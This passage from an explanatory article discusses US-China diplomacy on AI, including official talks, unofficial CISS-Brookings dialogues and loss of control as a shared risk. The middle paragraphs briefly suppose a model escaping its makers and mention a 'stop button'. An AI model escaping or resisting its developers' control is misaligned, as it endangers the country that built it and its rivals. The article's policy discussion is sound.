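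That last item is hard to reconcile with the others. It may look reasonable in Beijing, since a country that falls behind will have little say over the rules, but in Washington it looks like racing. A new organisation could help poorer countries test and use AI safely, but it would do much less to reduce the rivalry unless the leading countries accepted limits on themselves.

Talks between China and the United States bear more directly on the rivalry. Their first official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, ended without a joint statement. In May 2026 their leaders met in Beijing and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CISS, the Tsinghua University centre. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019. Officials can draw on this earlier work, although experts who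 do not speak for their governments can agree much more easily.

Loss of control over AI may be one of the easier subjects for such talks, because a model that escaped its makers would endanger the country that built it as well as its rivals. The 2024 governance framework and Zhang Jun's remark about a stop button both touch on this risk. Que's outline describes a different danger, in which AI upsets the balance between states.

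A government might still see this danger as a reason to build such systems first, believing it would be more careful than its rival. But the danger also means both countries could gain from exchanging information. They could, for example, agree on how to warn each other if one lost control of a model, without having to reveal how their models work.
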